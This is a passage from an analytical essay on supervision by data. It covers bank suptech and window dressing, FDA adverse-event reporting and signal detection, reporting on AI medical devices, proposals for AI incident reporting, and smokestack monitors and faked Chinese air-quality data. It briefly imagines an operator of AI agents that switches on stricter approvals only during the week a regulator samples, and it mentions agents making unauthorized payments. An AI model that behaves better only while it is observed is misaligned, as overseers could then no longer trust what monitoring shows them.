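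When a script copies a bank's records directly, nobody at the bank retypes figures or rearranges a spreadsheet at the end of the month, so those errors should disappear. But somebody still has to write the script, and any mistake in it recurs every time it runs. If a bank launches a new lending product and forgets to add it to the script, every extraction arrives on time and in the right format but without the new loans. The central bank could catch this by comparing the extracted loans with the total in the bank's audited accounts, which is a good reason to keep collecting totals after moving to transaction records.

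The system led to cleaner customer records, but there seems to be no public evaluation of whether it helped Rwanda's supervisors spot weak lenders sooner. The system's wide reach does not prove that pulling data improves supervision.

### Software that supervisors came to depend on

Evidence on the tools that analyse this data is better, though most of it comes from regulators describing their own work. *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024) surveyed 32 authorities for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Of these, 72% assessed whether their tools had succeeded, and all of them reported at least one successfully deployed tool. The remaining 28% may also have had successful tools but not checked.

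Nearly all the authorities that judged success looked at how much staff used the tool, while only a small minority counted the supervisory problems it had found. A widely used dashboard would therefore count as a success under the usage measure even if it had never led supervisors to question a bank.

By a stricter test, a tool is critical if supervisors could not do the job without it. Of the authorities, 17 (53%) had at least one critical tool. Almost two thirds of these had one for assessing financial risk, the most common kind, although fewer than half of the authorities reporting successful tools counted risk assessment among their successes. Such software appears hard to build but valuable when it works. The critical tools tended to use detailed data and fit into supervisors' existing work. Tools that added a step or needed a specialist to run them often went unused.

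Gambacorta and colleagues used a larger survey, of 112 authorities in 97 countries, to study why some adopt more tools than others. Authorities with institution-wide strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech had about 20 more applications on average than those with none of the three. Having a dedicated suptech unit was most closely tied to the number of tools an authority put into use. The strategies may not cause the difference, since an authority that is already enthusiastic about technology will probably both write strategies and build tools. The number of applications is also a poor measure of the quality of supervision. EU regulators alone have more than 400 suptech projects, finished or in development, and ESMA set up a code-sharing network partly because regulators kept building similar tools.

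Regulators have so far automated less than the number of projects suggests. In a Bank of Portugal pilot, language software could automatically verify up to 20% of the compliance rules for credit agreements, according to Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Amazon Web Services (2025). Amazon sells cloud computing to regulators, so it has no obvious reason to understate the result. Newer language models could probably check a larger share, but they would still need complete records.

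### Accurate figures from an unusual day

Banks can mislead supervisors without reporting anything false. Suppose a bank has €20 billion of capital and €500 billion of assets for most of the quarter, a ratio of 4%. Just before 30 June it lets €50 billion of short-term lending run off, and a few days later it lends the money out again. Its filing correctly reports a ratio of 4.4% on 30 June, but the bank was riskier for almost all of the quarter.

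This practice is called window dressing. Banks often do it with repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. Lehman Brothers used an aggressive version before it collapsed in 2008. It treated some of its repo borrowing as sales of the bonds, which took about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of that year's second quarter, according to its court-appointed bankruptcy examiner.

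More frequent data can expose window dressing. EU firms have reported individual repos and similar deals since July 2020, so a supervisor can look for lending that vanishes on 30 June and returns in July, though ESMA says the number of these deals that only one side has reported "remains too high". Detecting the dip does not remove the incentive for it, because a bank still benefits from shrinking on the last day of the quarter if the rule counts only that day. Basing the ratio on a daily average would remove most of the benefit, since the bank would have to stay small all quarter to look small. An operator of AI agents that knew which week the regulator would sample could do something similar, for instance by switching on stricter approvals for that week.

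### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Its parent company's published accounts for that year showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books. The company's equity was about $16 billion. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

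Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to interest-rate risk was visible without access to a secret database. According to an April 2023 review by the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, examiners identified weaknesses in how it managed that risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, so poor analysis contributed to the supervisory failure as well as slow action.

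Daily deposit figures would have helped supervisors follow the run, but by then they had only hours to respond to a problem that had been visible for months. Prenio observes that supervisors' willingness to act is a separate issue that suptech cannot solve. That willingness matters. Research cited by Gambacorta and colleagues found that banks take less risk under closer scrutiny, even without formal enforcement.

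Supervisors are more likely to act on a warning sign if the response is decided in advance. Since 1991, US law has required compulsory steps for banks whose capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital ratios never fell below those levels because they left out the losses on its bonds.

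## Drug safety reports and the search for signals

Drug regulators, unlike most bank supervisors, often don't know in advance what information to ask for, because a drug may cause a harm that nobody has seen before. Suppose a company tests a new drug on 3,000 people, and the drug destroys the liver of one patient in 20,000. The trial will probably include no such patient, so the first cases will appear only after doctors have prescribed the drug widely. Regulators learn of these cases mainly through spontaneous reports, in which somebody who suspects that a drug has caused harm tells its maker or the regulator.

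Patients or doctors are usually the first to notice a drug's side effects, whereas banks write their own filings. Even if a drug company mishandles a report, a hospital can still see the patient.

### From a hospital to the FDA

Suppose a 58-year-old woman starts taking an arthritis drug, and five weeks later her liver fails. Her doctor suspects the drug and can report the case to either the FDA or the manufacturer, but has no legal duty to do so. Most reports reach the FDA through manufacturers. Ball and Dal Pan (2022) write in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* that the FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public.

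When the manufacturer hears of the case, it checks for an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. If it has all four, it must prepare an individual case safety report, even if it doesn't believe the drug caused the reaction. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related".

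The deadline depends on whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. Death, hospitalization, lasting disability and birth defects count as serious. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of learning about it. Other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual. The woman's liver failure would reach the FDA in about two weeks, but a headache caused by an older drug could take 14 months.

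The report follows E2B, a standard from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug makers agree on technical rules. Her report might include the following.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Code 0417, female, 58, 71 kg |
| Event | Liver failure, 9 March, recovering |
| Suspect drug | 20 mg daily from 2 February, with lot number |
| After she stopped the drug | Liver tests improved |
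| After she restarted it | Not restarted |
| Other medicines | Occasional paracetamol |
| Reporter | Hospital doctor |
| Narrative | A few paragraphs on what happened |

Since 1 October 2026, companies that send reports directly from their databases have had to use the third version of E2B, while companies that can't do so can enter reports in a web form (FDA). The new version records seriousness separately for each event, according to FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026). If a patient had both a serious reaction and a mild rash, the old version would have marked the whole case, including the rash, as serious.

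The company also translates the doctor's words into MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which has more than 80,000 entries at its most detailed level. "Liver failure" and "hepatic failure" both lead to the same preferred term, so software counts them together. "Acute hepatic failure" and "hepatic necrosis" are separate preferred terms, and an analyst who searches for only one of these three preferred terms will miss cases. MedDRA therefore includes ready-made groups of related terms. Reporters cannot invent their own terms, but they can request new ones, and the organisation that maintains the dictionary updates it twice a year. A similar arrangement would have helped the SEC, which lets companies create their own XBRL tags.

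The FDA may receive the same case several times. The doctor might report it to both the agency and the company, and the hospital pharmacist might report it too. If the woman took two suspect drugs, both makers could file reports. These copies rarely match exactly, since one may give her age as 58 and another only her year of birth. In 2022 Ball and Dal Pan described an FDA program that finds duplicates by comparing both the structured fields and the narratives. The agency was still fitting the program into its workflow.

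Finally, reviewers at the FDA judge whether the drug probably caused the harm. They look at the timing, at what happened when the patient stopped taking it, and at other explanations, such as too much paracetamol. Ball and Dal Pan say this still relies mainly on expert judgment. None of the algorithms they reviewed was accurate enough to work without a person checking. Today's language models would probably do better at reading the narratives, but no model can recover information missing from a report, such as a blood test result.

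If a series of cases looks convincing, the FDA can change the drug's label, require further studies or, rarely, seek the drug's removal from the market. The FDA also publishes lists of potential signals it is looking into, as its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals* explains.

FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Postmarketing Adverse Experience Reporting* (2026) estimates that 682 respondents send 1.25 million 15-day alerts a year, plus 838,000 other case reports. The industry spends an estimated 3.6 million hours a year on reporting and 24.6 million on keeping records. Together, that is about 14,000 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours per worker. This total depends heavily on the FDA's assumption that most records take 16 hours each.

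### The merged system

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases of reports on drugs, vaccines, devices, foods and other products. According to the FDA, the old databases handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million annually to run, or roughly $6 a report. The agency expects to save about $120 million over five years.

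The FDA now publishes reports through AEMS in real time instead of quarterly. That helps outside researchers, but it speeds up only publication. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the launch did not change what companies must submit, so a report that appears today may still describe an event from last year.

The FDA planned to add medical device reports by the end of May. The old device database, MAUDE, was awkward to use. A search covered only the past ten years and returned at most 500 records (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction*, 2026). The move may have run late, since The Capitol Forum was still using MAUDE in mid-July for its *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026).

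### Calculating a signal

Nobody can read millions of reports a year with equal care, so analysts use statistics to decide where to look. The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. Suppose the database contains these reports.

| | Reports that mention liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
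| The arthritis drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

Dividing 2% by 0.2% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10. If liver failure had been as common in this drug's reports as in reports for other drugs, only two of the 1,000 would have mentioned it.

Small numbers can produce large ratios by chance. A single liver report among 100 reports on a drug would give a ratio of 5. A common rule of thumb therefore requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a statistical test result that is unlikely to arise by chance. The FDA uses a more cautious calculation that pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1. Duplicate reports can also inflate the ratio. If five of the 20 liver reports are copies, removing them lowers the ratio from 10 to about 7.5.

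A ratio of 10 is a signal, a statistical pattern that justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure or makes it ten times as likely. The 1,000 in the table is the number of reports, not the number of patients, and the database doesn't record the people who took the drug without harm. The ratio would be 10 whether 20,000 people took the drug or 10 million. With 20,000 people, 20 cases would mean one in 1,000, which might be enough to withdraw the drug. With 10 million, 20 cases would mean one in 500,000, which could be fewer than would have occurred anyway.

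The ratio can also change without any change in liver injuries. Suppose a television programme leads 1,000 more people to report that the drug gives them headaches. The drug now has 20 liver reports out of 2,000, and its ratio falls to 5. The ratio can mislead, too, because of which patients take the drug. A hepatitis drug will attract many liver reports because its users already have liver disease.

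Sales figures can provide a rough denominator for reporting rates. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, divided the number of spontaneous reports on two eye medicines by the number of daily doses sold, then compared the result with that of a study that had actively followed patients. But patients may not take every dose sold, and sales figures don't show who the patients were.

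### What goes unreported and what gets over-reported

Most side effects are never reported to regulators. The standard estimate comes from Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries. It found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, as *Why are there deadly drugs?* recounts. At that rate, the 20 liver reports would represent about 330 cases.

Reporting varies too much, though, to multiply every count by 17. Even severe cases are not reliably reported. Over six years, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review cites higher rates from Australia. Staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions in a study of 81 patients at one centre, and just under half of 80 severe allergic reactions to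 drugs other than antibiotics and similar medicines. The Australian studies are small, but they suggest that the extent of under-reporting depends on local habits.

Publicity can also drive up the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the tablets it sold in New Zealand. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the pills looked and tasted different. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports on the drug in 30 years. In the next 18 months, during heavy media coverage, it received more than 1,400, as Faasse, Cundy and Petrie described in the *BMJ* in 2009. Some patients may have needed their dose adjusted after the switch, but no plausible change in the tablets explains a roughly 2,000-fold rise in the yearly rate. Real-time publication could make such surges worse, since journalists can now watch the reports come in.

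Many reports that do arrive contain too little information. openFDA, the agency's public data service, counts device reports by the type of problem. For June to October 2026, 17,327 entries had the code for insufficient information, and 13,293 had the code for problems with no suitable code. Another 71,178 described an adverse event without any identified problem with the device or its use. One of the largest categories, with 162,212 entries, was the failure of an implant to bond with bone, which is mostly a dental problem. Dental implant makers report failures diligently, so the high count does not mean that their implants are the most dangerous devices.

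The FDA has also kept reports out of public view. For about two decades it let some device makers send summaries of familiar problems in place of individual reports, and it left those summaries out of the public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a hidden database. A surgeon who checked the public record would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. Accepting summaries was a reasonable way to save the agency's time, but that did not justify keeping them secret. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old data.

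*Why are there deadly drugs?* says there are documented cases of drug makers disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. A firm can do this by reporting a case under a milder term, which moves it out of the group that analysts are counting.

### Sentinel and the missing denominator

Through the Sentinel network, the FDA queries data that stays with the insurers and health care organisations that hold it. The data includes records of patients who came to no harm as well as those who did.

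To check the arthritis drug, the FDA would define a new user, perhaps as an adult who fills a first prescription and has had no liver diagnosis in the previous six months. It would list the diagnosis codes that count as liver failure and choose a comparison group, such as new users of an older arthritis drug. Each organisation would then run the query and return only totals. One might find four cases among 60,000 new users and another might find two among 40,000, for a total of six in 100,000. If the older drug had five or six in 100,000, the signal would look much less worrying, although such small numbers could not rule out a moderate difference.

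The FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner, in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, and soon received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report it, which made the new drug look worse by comparison. FDA staff used Sentinel's pilot version to compare actual bleeding rates. Southworth, Reichman and Unger reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 that bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran.

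This comparison did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA-led study of more than 134,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, did adjust for them and found far fewer brain bleeds with dabigatran, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The spontaneous reports had exaggerated the danger, and the quick query had understated the risk of gut bleeding. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, but comparing rates fairly also requires accounting for differences between the patients who took each drug.

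Sentinel uses only what insurers and clinics record. It will miss a painkiller that someone buys at a supermarket, and a patient who feels suicidal but tells no doctor. Slow harms are hard to detect because Americans drop out of an organisation's records when they change insurers. Very rare harms may produce too few cases to detect, even in a large network. Analysts can scan thousands of diagnoses at once for unexpected harms, but they can find only those that have a diagnosis code.

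US law reflects these limits. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a company to study a safety problem after a drug's approval, but only if it finds that spontaneous reports and its active monitoring system, Sentinel, will not be enough. Spontaneous reporting continues alongside Sentinel because a doctor can notice something strange before anybody knows what to query.

### Why AI medical devices generate so few reports

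By August 2024, the FDA had authorized 950 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Many help doctors read scans. The devices come under the same adverse-event reporting system as pacemakers and hip implants, so they offer a direct test of how well such reporting works for AI.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 36 of them, or 5.2%, had any adverse-event report. Those devices had 489 reported events, 458 of which were malfunctions. The rate was lower than for comparable devices without AI.

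Recalls affected 5.8% of the AI devices, slightly more than had any adverse-event report. At least a few devices therefore had a problem serious enough for a recall without a single report in the database. AI devices may still be safer than other devices, since software that highlights a shadow on a scan cannot directly cause an injury such as a punctured artery.

Errors by these devices are also hard to notice. A patient collapses if a pacemaker stops, but if software misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and the patient may learn of the cancer a year later from a different hospital. Staff there are unlikely to ask which program read the earlier scan, or which version. Some harms show up only across many cases. A program that misses 8% of tumours in one group of patients and 4% in another can look normal to every doctor who uses it.

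The vocabulary for device problems also makes AI failures harder to find. The international list has 27 main categories, and the one for software covers ordinary programs and AI systems together. The recall study *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* looked for reports on AI devices by searching for the names of products and their makers. A regulator who wanted to know whether AI devices were failing in some new way would have to build a list of the devices first, then read the narratives in the reports.

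### Adverse-event reporting for AI in general

Some of the best-developed proposals for AI borrow from this system. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that governments should collect reports of harm from AI after its release, because general-purpose models behave in ways that pre-release tests do not reveal and developers know much more about the problems than regulators do. They add that a firm has less room for interpretation when it reports something that has already happened than when it assesses its own risks. An agency with little money can also wait for reports to arrive, whereas licensing or auditing would require it to inspect every firm.

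One paper reviewed 21 studies of reporting systems and compared 11 systems in health, transport and digital security. Based on this evidence, it recommends requiring core AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting users and other companies report lesser harms voluntarily. Firms that report promptly and honestly would get some protection from punishment, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Agencies would share the reports, publish anonymized data and revise the list of reportable events as they learned more. Some governments have since made certain incident reports compulsory for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

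The argument for learning from actual harm is strong. In drug safety, trials miss rare reactions that doctors later find. The recommendation to start with a narrow list is harder to reconcile with the paper's title, because a list of named failures will mostly catch those its drafters had imagined. The drug rule avoids this problem by sorting events by how severe the outcome was and whether the label mentions it, without listing which organs might fail. An AI rule could do the same. The criterion "an agent caused a financial loss above $100,000" would cover causes nobody had thought of, while "an agent was tricked by a malicious web page" would cover only one. Gailmard and colleagues partly allow for this by focusing on high-severity incidents and keeping a voluntary channel open.

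The drug rule's idea of an unexpected event would need more adaptation. It works for drugs because each approved drug has a label that lists its known reactions. AI developers publish documents about their models' known weaknesses, but these vary in detail, and a developer could make almost any failure "expected" by describing weaknesses vaguely. A regulator would probably have to control the wording of these documents, as the FDA does with drug labels.

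Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without base rates, such as how often people use a model for a given task. Drug safety reports lack the same denominator, but it should be much easier to supply for AI. A drug maker doesn't know when a patient swallows a pill, whereas a company that hosts an agent can count its runs. If the company reported 20 unauthorized payments along with 4 million payment tasks, the regulator could calculate a rate of one in 200,000 and compare it with last month's. The count of unauthorized payments would still be too low if customers missed some, and the figures would leave out models that people run on their own computers.

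They also concede that reporting works only if people recognise a reportable event. This may be the more serious weakness for AI agents. The woman with liver failure went to a hospital, where trained staff examined her and wrote down what they found. A user whose agent chooses a worse insurance policy has no symptom to notice and no equivalent of a doctor. Drug regulators needed Sentinel even though most severe reactions bring the patient to a clinic. Regulators of agents would probably need to search logs from the beginning, and use spontaneous reports to find harms that nobody knew to search for.

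The evidence that reporting systems improve safety is weaker than the paper suggests. Many of its examples show that a system collected useful information or prompted a warning, not that fewer people were harmed. Its figures on cybersecurity, such as 3 million vulnerabilities fixed after warnings to private organisations, come from the director of the agency that sent the warnings. Some of its better examples are not spontaneous reporting. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which it cites for detecting signals quickly, analyses health records and therefore has a denominator, the number of people vaccinated. Sentinel, which the paper credits with starting from narrow criteria and expanding later, does not receive reports either.

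RADAR, a group of academic researchers, used case reports to investigate suspected reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence that the group brought problems to light faster than the FDA did alone. This suggests that the quality of the investigation matters at least as much as the number of reports, and it is a good reason to give outside researchers access to the data.

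Cost is another weak point. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the paper's four authors, says that these systems don't necessarily need massive new spending. That is true of a small system, but the FDA's databases alone cost $37 million a year before the merger, not counting the reviewers, and the US AI Safety Institute's whole budget for 2024 was $10 million. This is partly why it is sensible to start with a few severe events. An agency that invited everyone to report every chatbot error would soon have millions of reports and too few staff to read them.

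*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea and makes adverse-event reporting one of its eight principles for the state. Gailmard, Spence and Ho all worked on that report too, so this is not an independent endorsement.

The drug rule is a good precedent for the proposal on legal protection. The FDA may withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to keep records and file reports, but filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm (eCFR). Without similar protection, an AI company's lawyers would have reason to advise against reporting anything uncertain, and early signals are nearly always uncertain.

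## Smokestack monitors and what happened when nobody checked them

A continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS) is a set of instruments in a smokestack that records pollution every hour. Unlike a drug safety report, it doesn't depend on somebody noticing a harm first. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used CEMS data to run the Acid Rain Program since 1995, and the results are probably the best available evidence for supervision by data. Similar instruments elsewhere have produced false or misleading figures, usually because nobody independent checked the readings or because the readings had no consequences.

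### How the Acid Rain Program counts tons

Coal contains sulphur, so burning it releases sulphur dioxide (SO2), which later falls as acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped total SO2 emissions from US power stations. The EPA divides the cap into allowances of one ton each. At the end of the year, a plant must hold an allowance for every ton it emitted, and it can buy them from plants that have some to spare. A plant that under-reported its emissions would need fewer allowances and could sell the rest, so the market depends on honest measurement.

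A coal plant uses one instrument to measure the concentration of SO2 in its stack gas and another to measure how fast the gas flows. Software multiplies the two to get tons per hour. The instruments drift with age, so the plant has to keep testing them. According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), the plant feeds the SO2 monitor gases of known concentration every day, and the error must stay within 5% of the instrument's span, which is roughly the top of its scale. Every quarter, the plant repeats the test at three concentrations.

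Once or twice a year, a testing team also measures the gas in the stack with a separate reference method and compares the results with the monitor's. The difference can normally be no more than 10%, but a plant within 7.5% needs only one test a year. If the monitor reads too low, the plant must scale up the emissions it reports, but it can't scale them down if the monitor reads too high.

Three EPA employees, Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), describe how the agency handles the data in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*. Plants record emissions hourly but report them quarterly. The EPA gives plants software that checks the format and calculations before they file, much as bank regulators did with the Call Report. It keeps some of its other tools private, so a plant can make its file pass the published checks without knowing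 whether it will pass the private ones. One private tool looks for plants with suspicious statistics, such as fuel use that doesn't rise and fall with electricity output, and lists them for a visit.

The penalty for excess emissions is automatic. In 2004 the owners of four units, out of 3,391 in the program, emitted 465 tons more than their allowances covered. They paid $2,963 per ton, or about $1.4 million, when buying enough allowances would have cost $139,500. They also had to make up the 465 tons the following year. The EPA did not have to sue or argue about the size of the fine. The penalty rises with inflation and is about $5,200 per ton for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025).

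The EPA doesn't require the full set of instruments everywhere, so most of the cost falls on the units that produce most of the pollution. Units that burn gas or oil can usually calculate their SO2 from the amount of fuel and its sulphur content. In 2023 only 16.4% of the units in a related SO2 program measured it with CEMS, but those units produced 99% of the emissions (EPA's *Progress Report* (2024)).

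The agency also set accuracy standards before the technology could meet them. When it wrote the rules in 1993, few stacks had flow monitors, and field tests showed that the monitors could achieve an error of 15%. The EPA allowed errors of up to 15% through 1999 and 10% from 2000. Many companies said the 10% limit was impossible to meet, but Schakenbach and colleagues report that the average error in 2000 was 3.3%.

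### What a missing hour costs

Monitors break down, and a plant might be tempted to let one break down when emissions are high. The EPA therefore requires a figure for every hour that a unit runs, and the plant must substitute a value for any hour without a valid reading. The formula for that value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the unit's last 8,760 operating hours (one year for a unit that never stops) with valid data.

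The table applies the rule in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* to an invented coal unit whose monitor fails. The unit normally emits SO2 at 400 parts per million (ppm), which for a unit of its size is one ton an hour. Over the last 720 valid hours before the failure, 90% of readings were no higher than 480 ppm, 95% were no higher than 520, and the highest was 700. The worst coal the unit might burn could produce 2,000. The readings just before and after the gap in the data are both 400.

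| Availability | 6-hour gap | 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 ppm, 6 tons | 480 ppm, 36 tons |
| 90% to 95% | 400 ppm, 6 tons | 520 ppm, 39 tons |
| 80% to 90% | 700 ppm, 10.5 tons | 700 ppm, 52.5 tons |
| Below 80% | 2,000 ppm, 30 tons | 2,000 ppm, 150 tons |

If the unit kept emitting one ton an hour, the true figures are 6 and 30 tons. A reliable plant pays nothing extra for a short gap, which is fair because equipment fails. But a plant with a bad record has to report five times what it emitted. At the 2004 allowance price of $300, the 120 extra tons in the last cell would cost $36,000. If the plant had no allowances to cover them, the penalty would be about $356,000. A unit that ran all year would fall below 95% after losing about 18 days of data, and below 80% after losing 73.

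A plant with a scrubber, which removes SO2 from the gas, may use the table's lower values only if other records show that the scrubber was working during the gap. Otherwise, it must report the maximum potential concentration, which is 2,000 ppm in this example. Suppose the scrubber breaks, the true concentration jumps to 1,500 ppm, and the operator switches off the monitor for 20 hours to hide it. If availability is above 95%, the table alone appears to let the plant report 400 ppm. Because the plant can't show that the scrubber was working, it must report 2,000 ppm, which is more than the monitor would have recorded.

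Plants used substitute values for only 0.6% of hourly measurements between 2015 and 2019, according to EPA (2021). About 42% of those substitutes came from the formulas most likely to overstate emissions, so the rules do penalize long or frequent gaps.

A regulator of AI agents could adopt the principle that a missing log counts against the operator. Choosing the substitute value would be harder, because the harm an agent could do in an unrecorded hour has no obvious limit, whereas the sulphur in the coal limits how much SO2 a plant can emit in an hour.

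### What the program achieved

The median SO2 monitor gave valid data for 99.8% of operating hours in 2020 (EPA, 2021). Every facility in the Acid Rain Program held enough allowances to cover its emissions in 2022, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2023). Over about ten years, Schakenbach and colleagues counted only nine enforcement cases about monitoring. Power plants emitted 852,000 tons of SO2 in 2022, 93% less than in 1995 (EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report*, 2024).

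Nearly all of this evidence comes from the agency that runs the program, and much of it rests on the plants' own reports. Satellites provide an outside check. In 2011 Vitali Fioletov and colleagues found that SO2 levels around the largest US coal plants had fallen by roughly 40% in a few years, close to the drop the plants reported.

The monitors are only part of the reason the air got cleaner. Plants also installed scrubbers to comply with other rules, and cheap natural gas replaced much of the coal. The 100% compliance rate also means little now, because the program's cap, 8.95 million tons since 2010, is more than ten times what plants emitted in 2022. Allowances are therefore plentiful and very cheap, which weakens the missing-data rule too, because a plant pays little for each exaggerated ton. Monitor availability has stayed high anyway, perhaps because regulators use the same monitors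 to enforce other air pollution rules.

In 2025, SO2 emissions from coal plants rose by 18%, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons, as the Trump administration promoted coal (E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*). The monitors recorded the increase, but the Acid Rain Program's cap was too high to prevent it.

The system also has an apparent conflict of interest, since plants pay the teams that test their monitors. Schakenbach and colleagues list two safeguards. Plants announce tests in advance so that officials can watch, and a plant representative certifies the data under threat of a fine or prison. The EPA can also compare the emissions with fuel and electricity figures, which makes it harder to produce convincing false data.

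### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

Chinese city officials had good reason to report clean air, because the central government considered air quality when deciding promotions. Between 2006 and 2010, cities with automated monitors could earn up to 20 points for air quality in an annual ranking. A city earned all 20 if at least 85% of its days were "blue-sky days", meaning days with an air pollution index below 100, and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. The cities supplied the data themselves, and nobody independent verified it.

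If a city reports honestly, days just above the cut-off should be about as common as days just below it. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for a sudden break at the cut-off in daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. About half the cities had one for PM10, the particles up to 10 micrometres wide that usually determined whether a day met the cut-off. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined this, showed no such break.

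A city could also gain blue-sky days honestly, such as by closing factories when it risked missing its annual target. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this might produce more days somewhat below the pollution cutoff but not a sharp break at it, because nobody can control the air that precisely. They describe their results as evidence consistent with manipulation because they had no independent measurements to compare with the official ones. Suspicious figures were more common on clear days, when a false claim of clean air would be harder to spot.

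*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that officials had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year. Yuyu Chen of Peking University and colleagues also found a break at the cut-off, but the index rose and fell with visibility and satellite measurements, so the rest of the data still had some value.

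This method detects cheating only near a threshold. If a city cut every reading by a third, there would be no break at 100 and the method would miss the cheating. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) could look for that kind of cheating because China automated its air monitoring in waves from 2012. Stations began sending readings to the central government in real time, so local officials could no longer edit them first. The PM10 instruments stayed the same.

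The researchers compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, but satellite data showed no jump. The average reported afterwards was 99.5, so cities had apparently been leaving out about a third of the pollution. Of the 74 cities with their own estimates, 33 had a statistically significant increase, which exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 of them. Poorer and dirtier cities tended to under-report more.

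Some of the jump may come from a stricter rule about missing readings. Before automation, a city needed only 12 hours of readings to report a daily average, so it could leave out the dirtiest half of the day. The new minimum was 20 hours. Even an accurate instrument can produce a false average if its owner chooses which hours to count. The EPA prevents this by requiring a figure for every operating hour.

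The false figures probably affected people's health decisions. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, although the government was also telling the public more about pollution at the time.

Cheating continued after monitoring was automated. In late October 2016 the authorities arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, among other sabotage, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). The data still reached Beijing unaltered, but the detectors were measuring air that had passed through cotton. That December China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime.

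Cities may also have influenced the private firms that run the stations. Firms don't run stations in their home cities, which should have made them more independent, but a city could still offer them work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signed related contracts with the firm assigned to its monitors, which raises the obvious suspicion that the city used the contracts to buy better readings.

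### Chinese smokestacks seen from above

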